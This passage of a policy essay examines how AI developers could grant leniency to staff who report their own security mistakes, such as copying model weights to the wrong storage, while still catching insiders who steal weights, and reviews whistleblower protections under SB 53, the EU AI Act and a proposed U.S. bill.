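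A nervous manner or a history of complaints wouldn't count. A second reviewer, who does similar work but has no close tie to the reporter, should also apply the criteria. Both reviewers should get the report at the same time. In the El Paso case, the FAA's member first saw the report at the committee's meeting, seven days after the accident.

The office should then tell the person who reported the mistake what it decided and what the company fixed. It shouldn't tell her whether the mistake set off an alert, because a thief could confess to a series of small mistakes to find out what the software detects.

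Publishing totals lets staff check whether the company keeps its word. The most useful figure would be how many people the company punished after they reported a mistake. The company should also publish what kinds of mistakes people reported and what it changed in response. The auditors of the airline programs found the same altitude and checklist errors, with the same proposed remedies, quarter after quarter. Yearly totals are safer than monthly ones at a small company, where colleagues could guess who was involved in a single case.

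Other controls reduce the need to judge anybody. If a second person must approve every copy of a checkpoint, that person may notice a wrong destination, and a thief has to fool or recruit a colleague. But with 40 copies a day and five minutes per approval, staff would spend more than three hours a day on approvals, and approvers may stop reading such similar requests. Narrow access can prevent the same mistake without requiring approval for every copy.

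### A checkpoint in the wrong place

Suppose a company has adopted the reporting rules but not yet two-person approval. At 2:10 p.m., an engineer tries to copy a checkpoint to her team's backup storage but picks a similar name and sends it to storage that outside testers can read. She notices at 5:00 and reports it. On another day, a thief makes the same copy on purpose at 2:10. An accomplice with a tester's account starts downloading it, and at 5:00 the thief submits a report worded exactly like hers, hoping to make the copy look like a mistake.

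| Step | Honest engineer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Security locks the storage at 5:05 | Nobody has opened the checkpoint | A tester's account has downloaded about 29 gigabytes |
| The office compares the report with the logs | They match | They match |
| Two reviewers apply the written criteria | She meets none of them | The download meets one, so the case goes to security |
| The company decides on the waiver | It applies | It waits for the inquiry, and he loses it if evidence shows that he acted deliberately |
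| The office reports back | The company is renaming the storage areas | Security is looking into the download |

Security can't catch this thief by comparing his report with the logs, because he described his copy accurately. They can distinguish him from the engineer by checking whether somebody used the misplaced checkpoint, which doesn't require guessing at his character. They can start with the tester's account and look for a link to him.

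This rule will sometimes lead to an inquiry into an honest person. If a curious tester had opened the engineer's checkpoint, her case would also have gone to security. If that happens to one misplaced file in 20, one honest reporter in 20 will face an inquiry, and some colleagues will hear about it and keep quiet next time. The company can reduce the damage by investigating the tester first, leaving the engineer's pay and ordinary access unchanged, and keeping the waiver in force unless it finds separate evidence of a deliberate act.

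A more careful thief might report the copy before his accomplice accesses it. He would meet none of the criteria and go unpunished, but the company would lock the checkpoint, and he would gain only some knowledge of how the company responds. If he repeated the "mistake", the company could require approval for his copies without accusing him of anything. It could do the same for an honest engineer who kept confusing the names.

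A thief might report one copy to distract attention from a second. The office could find the second copy in the logs, but it could also find a copy that an honest engineer made that morning and forgot. Before referring anyone, the office should ask an open question, such as whether the person copied anything else that week. Showing the person the log would be kinder, but it would also show a thief what the company knows.

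Reviewing the reports takes fairly little staff time. If the company receives 200 reports a year and two reviewers each spend two hours on every one, they spend 800 hours in total, less than half of one person's working year. The larger drawback is that the company gives up punishing some people who were careless, and perhaps an occasional person who did harm on purpose but whose intent it can't prove. The security team keeps its alerts and can still investigate a thief who reports nothing.

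### What companies and the law promise now

Existing protections mostly cover people who report wrongdoing or danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

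Companies have since put some promises in writing. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. An engineer could presumably use such a channel to report a breach she caused herself. Protection from retaliation covers the act of reporting, but it doesn't settle whether the company may discipline her for the breach.

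California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has the same limit. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) protects certain employees who disclose that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's AI transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. A company that has built this channel could extend it to honest mistakes with little extra work.

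LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out several gaps in the law. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had "reasonable cause" to believe the report, a higher standard. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue.

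SB 53 might indirectly give the engineer with the checkpoint some protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains, and they break the law if they don't follow it. If her copy put the company in breach, her report could count as a protected disclosure. If she then showed in court that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law doesn't guarantee leniency for the mistake itself, so the company might meet that standard by showing that it dismisses everyone who misplaces weights.

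The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it also covers family members, whom SB 53 leaves out. It protects people from retaliation for reporting, but ordinary law still governs liability for their other acts. The engineer made her copy before she revealed anything, so the directive would probably not excuse the copying.

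The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, comes closest of any bill to covering a self-report. It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which includes any lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. That definition fits a misplaced checkpoint, regardless of who caused the lapse, but it fits a mislabeled batch of data poorly because the error wouldn't help anyone steal anything. The bill's other category, the "AI violation", covers breaches of federal law and failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to Congress Docket.

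The bill would cover independent contractors and protect reports made inside the company or to regulators and Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it was still in committee in mid-2026. Its ban on retaliation for reporting might again leave the company free to punish the mistake that the person reported. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could also fail to cover outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law.

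The White House accord of September 2026 is about oversight of companies rather than the treatment of individual employees. Its four commitments are voluntary, though Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called them "morally binding". One is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. That commitment doesn't protect employees who admit their own mistakes or report wrongdoing, but an auditor could ask each company how it treats people who report their own mistakes, and check what happened to those who did.
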